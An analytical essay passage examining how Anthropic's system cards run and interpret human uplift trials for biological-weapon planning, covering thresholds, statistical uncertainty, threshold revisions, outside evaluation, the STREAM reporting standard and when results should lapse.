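Measuring uplift avoids these problems, but few companies have done it. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, listed a trial only for Anthropic. Anthropic has since published several more, so its system cards, the reports it issues with new models, are the best public record of how a developer turns a trial into a decision.

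For the trial reported with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired participants through two contracting firms and put 8 to 10 in each group. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic explained that it compares AI with the internet because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the steps.

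The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, and a group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Anthropic reported uplifts of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. The system card doesn't show how the analysis produced these numbers. It does say that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attack, which also takes practical skill, materials and persistence, and that Anthropic applied a similar threshold anyway to be conservative.

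Two thresholds with a grey area between them are better than one, because they let a developer report that a result is inconclusive. But the upper threshold could not have been reached in this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic's alternative test, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means a rise of 80 percentage points, since the largest possible rise was 75. A developer that sets a ratio as its limit should first check that the control group's likely score is low enough for the ratio to be reached.

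Later trials used people with PhDs and a harder task, writing a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the original marking scheme, which included 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the work.

| Model | People with the model | Control group | Result | Level that would count as notable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 2025 | 10 | 11 | 1.97 times the control score, 5.8 critical failures | Over 2 times, or under 4.5 failures |
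| Opus 4.6, 2026 | 10 | Size not given in its system card | 6.6 critical failures | Under 1.8 failures |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | 12 | 6 | 64% against 37%, 4.3 critical failures | Under 1.8 failures |

In the Mythos Preview trial, 28 people took part, including 10 who used Opus 4.6. The total of 33 sometimes given also counts five runs by AI agents alone.

The trials differed in ways that make the models hard to compare. People had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial but only two in the earlier Opus 4 trial, and the published ratios imply that the control groups scored about 34% and 27% respectively. Anthropic rightly used each trial's own control group, which gave a ratio of 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Using the earlier control group would have given 2.4 and put the model over the limit. Anthropic later reported the average score with Opus 4.5 as 0.61, down from 0.668 in the original system card, without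 explaining the difference.

In one of the other trials it ran alongside these, Anthropic split 20 molecular biologists into two groups, one using Claude and one using only the internet, and asked them for reports on novel biological methods. The Claude group scored about twice as high. Anthropic had said beforehand that it was looking for both a significant difference and at least some complete successes, but the graders found no plan that was clearly likely to succeed.

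By the middle of 2026, control groups had become less common. Anthropic gave ten biologists Mythos Preview for a second planning exercise and reported no control group. In June, it described an exercise in which five three-person teams planned with Mythos 5, again with no control group. It also described a chemistry trial in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. It said the chemists with the model gained significantly but published no scores. For Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied on expert ratings and a team exercise, and reported no controlled trial.

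Without a control group, these exercises can't measure uplift, but they can show whether anyone produced a workable plan, which may be more important. In the June exercise, all five teams' plans had critical gaps. But five is a small sample. Even if one team in three could produce a workable plan, there would be a 13% chance that none of the five would.

### When a ratio is close to the line

Anthropic gave the Opus 4 scores as 63% ± 13% and 25% ± 13%, but did not define the "±". It could be the standard deviation between participants, a 95% margin of error on each average, or the standard error of each average. For a ratio of two averages, the uncertainty is roughly

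standard error of ln(ratio) = √((SE₁ ÷ score₁)² + (SE₂ ÷ score₂)²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages and ln is the natural logarithm. If 13 points is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, each standard error is 13 ÷ √9, or 4.3 points. The formula then gives 0.19, and the 95% interval is 2.53 multiplied or divided by e^(1.96 × 0.19).

| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4, measured at 2.53 times | Sonnet 4, measured at 1.70 times |
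|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between people | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin of error on each average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error of each average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

For Opus 4, the interval includes 2.8 under either definition. Anthropic did not publish an interval, but it also judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out the danger, and it added safeguards. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, but the trial by itself supports that only under the first definition.

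Even on that reading, if the true uplift from Opus 4 were exactly 2.53 times, about 29% of repeated trials would give a ratio above 2.8. The measured ratio depends heavily on the control group's score, and would have been 2.8 if that group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%. Anthropic would have needed about 120 people in each group to get an interval with an upper end no higher than 2.8.

The Opus 4.5 result of 1.97 was even closer to the threshold of 2. If scores varied between people by the same 13 points, its 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.5. As with a margin, the developer should compare the threshold with the upper end of the interval. This also gives the developer a reason to recruit more people, because a larger sample would narrow the interval.

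### Moving the line

After the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic changed its threshold for critical failures from fewer than 4.5 out of 18 to fewer than 1.8. It said the new threshold better represented the obstacles people meet when they turn a written protocol into physical work. The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, because its 6.6 failures were above both thresholds. But people using the next model, Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3, which would have counted as an important signal under the old threshold.

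The arithmetic supports the new threshold. If the 18 failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 4.5 per plan would leave only about 0.6% of plans with none, while an average of 1.8 would leave about 15%. A model would therefore have crossed the old threshold when almost none of its plans could work. The better objection is that an average is the wrong thing to limit. A developer worried about rare successes should instead count the plans with no critical failures. None of Mythos Preview's 12 plans met that standard, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 22% (one-sided 95% limit).

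Even when a developer has a sound reason for moving a threshold, people may still suspect that it did so to suit itself. FINA and World Athletics also changed their limits, but neither sold the suits or shoes. Anthropic has continued to revise its policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and to the rules on redaction and review. An outside body could approve such changes before the next model is tested, or the developer could report results against both the old and new thresholds for a year.

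### Who runs the test

Oscar Pistorius's case shows that a badly run test can damage a decision even when the instruments work. The IAAF gave his expert no say in the protocol for the Cologne tests. Its council then received an inaccurate summary of the findings, and officials announced the result before the council voted. The Court of Arbitration for Sport criticised this conduct, though it decided the case on the evidence about the blades. If Pistorius's expert had helped plan the tests, he could have objected that they left out the start of the race.

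Anthropic has more control over its tests than the IAAF had. It sets the thresholds, chooses the version of the model, pays the graders and decides what to publish. It also has a large financial interest in the result. Hiring Deloitte to mark the plans guards against biased marking, but not against a badly chosen task or threshold. In the exercises with Mythos 5, the experts who guided the model in planning attacks also graded how feasible their own scenarios were.

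Small panels make this worse. Three chemists rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, comparing it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably doesn't reach the threshold for novel weapons, but criticises the company for relying on so few people. It also argues that one automated test gave the model two to ten times fewer resources than the humans it was compared with. A developer that gives its model too few resources in a danger test gets a more reassuring result.

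The same review mainly criticizes Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risk, though it let outsiders assess other risks before release. This was a step back in at least one respect, because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week each to test the biological abilities of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) named METR and the firm Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that had tested the new model before release, but did not say which risks each had examined.

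A week of early access is enough time for outside evaluators to look for alarming answers, but not to run a trial with people. They would be more useful if they could comment on the protocol before the trial begins and see every participant's score afterwards. Neither requires early access to the model, so these steps needn't delay a release. Evaluators should also be able to publish their disagreements without the developer's approval.

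### What developers can safely publish

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues produced after consulting 23 experts, would make such checks easier. It is a checklist for benchmark tests, with preliminary guidance for uplift studies. Under STREAM, developers should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they set those conditions in advance. They should also report the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the uncertainty of the scores, how far human graders agreed, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. That last item would show whether a company had in effect decided to release the model before considering the results.

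The Opus 4 trial met some items on the checklist and missed several others. Anthropic stated its thresholds, named the grader and said it had removed the safeguards. It did not define the margins, give the exact size of each group, say whether it had assigned people at random, or report how consistently Deloitte graded. McCaslin and colleagues use this trial as an example of a valuable test that outsiders could not properly scrutinise.

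Developers have good reason to withhold some details, because a list of the steps where Claude helped most, or of the critical errors that spoiled each plan, could help an attacker. STREAM proposes that developers leave out the sensitive material, show it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

But none of the gaps in the Opus 4 report involves biology, and nobody could use a sample size or a standard deviation to build a weapon. Security justifies withholding the task and the marking scheme, but developers should have to give a separate reason for withholding the statistics. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM assesses only how clearly a company reports a test, so a poor test with a thorough report can score well.

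### When a result should expire

The 2008 ruling applied only to Pistorius and only to the model of blade he was using. If he had changed blades, the IAAF could have tested him again. The panel also accepted that better science might one day prove that the existing blades gave him an advantage, which could reopen the case.

An AI model's name is a much less reliable guide to which version was tested. Anthropic usually runs its trials on an early version of a model with the safeguards removed, because trials take longer than automated tests. For Opus 4.5, it found the early and released versions equivalent on automated tests. For Mythos 5, it made no direct comparison but expected the two versions to be broadly similar. They probably are, but a sports federation would not approve a blade based on its expected similarity to an earlier prototype.

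Tools can matter as much as the model. Anthropic asked 18 of its technical staff, mostly heavy users of Claude Code, to evaluate Opus 4.5. Most said they would rather lose the new model than Claude Code, the software they used it through. If they are right, giving an old model better software could increase uplift more than replacing the model. In the Mythos Preview trial, AI agents with extra tools and no human help averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the people who had the model. Evaluators should therefore not apply a result for a chatbot to the same model running as an agent.

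The counterpart of "one athlete and one blade" is one version of a model with particular tools and safeguards, used by people with a stated level of skill. Retesting after every small update would be impractical, so developers need a way to extend an old result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as below the threshold for novel weapons partly because its results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. Extending a result this way is reasonable for one step, but Mythos 5.1 had no controlled trial of its own. Small differences can add up over several steps, so each new model should be compared with the last one tested in a controlled trial.

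A date would help too, and how soon it falls should depend on how close the result was to the threshold. If uplift grows at a steady rate,

months until the threshold = ln(threshold ÷ upper end of the interval) ÷ monthly growth rate

In Anthropic's virology trials, uplift rose from 1.32 times with Sonnet 3.7 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That is about 4.5% a month, though the figure is rough because conditions changed between the trials. If the upper end of the interval for Sonnet 3.7 was 1.7, growth at that rate would have taken it past a threshold of 2 in less than four months, and the result could no longer have ruled out uplift above the threshold. The Opus 4.5 result could not have ruled this out even when it was published, since its interval probably already extended beyond 2.

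Some models now remain the latest for less than four months. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September, then announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A finding that a model is below a threshold should therefore lapse when the developer releases a more capable version or adds significant new tools. It should also lapse after a few months even without such changes, because users get better at using the model they already have. The developer could renew the finding with a new trial, or keep the stronger safeguards on until it has done so.
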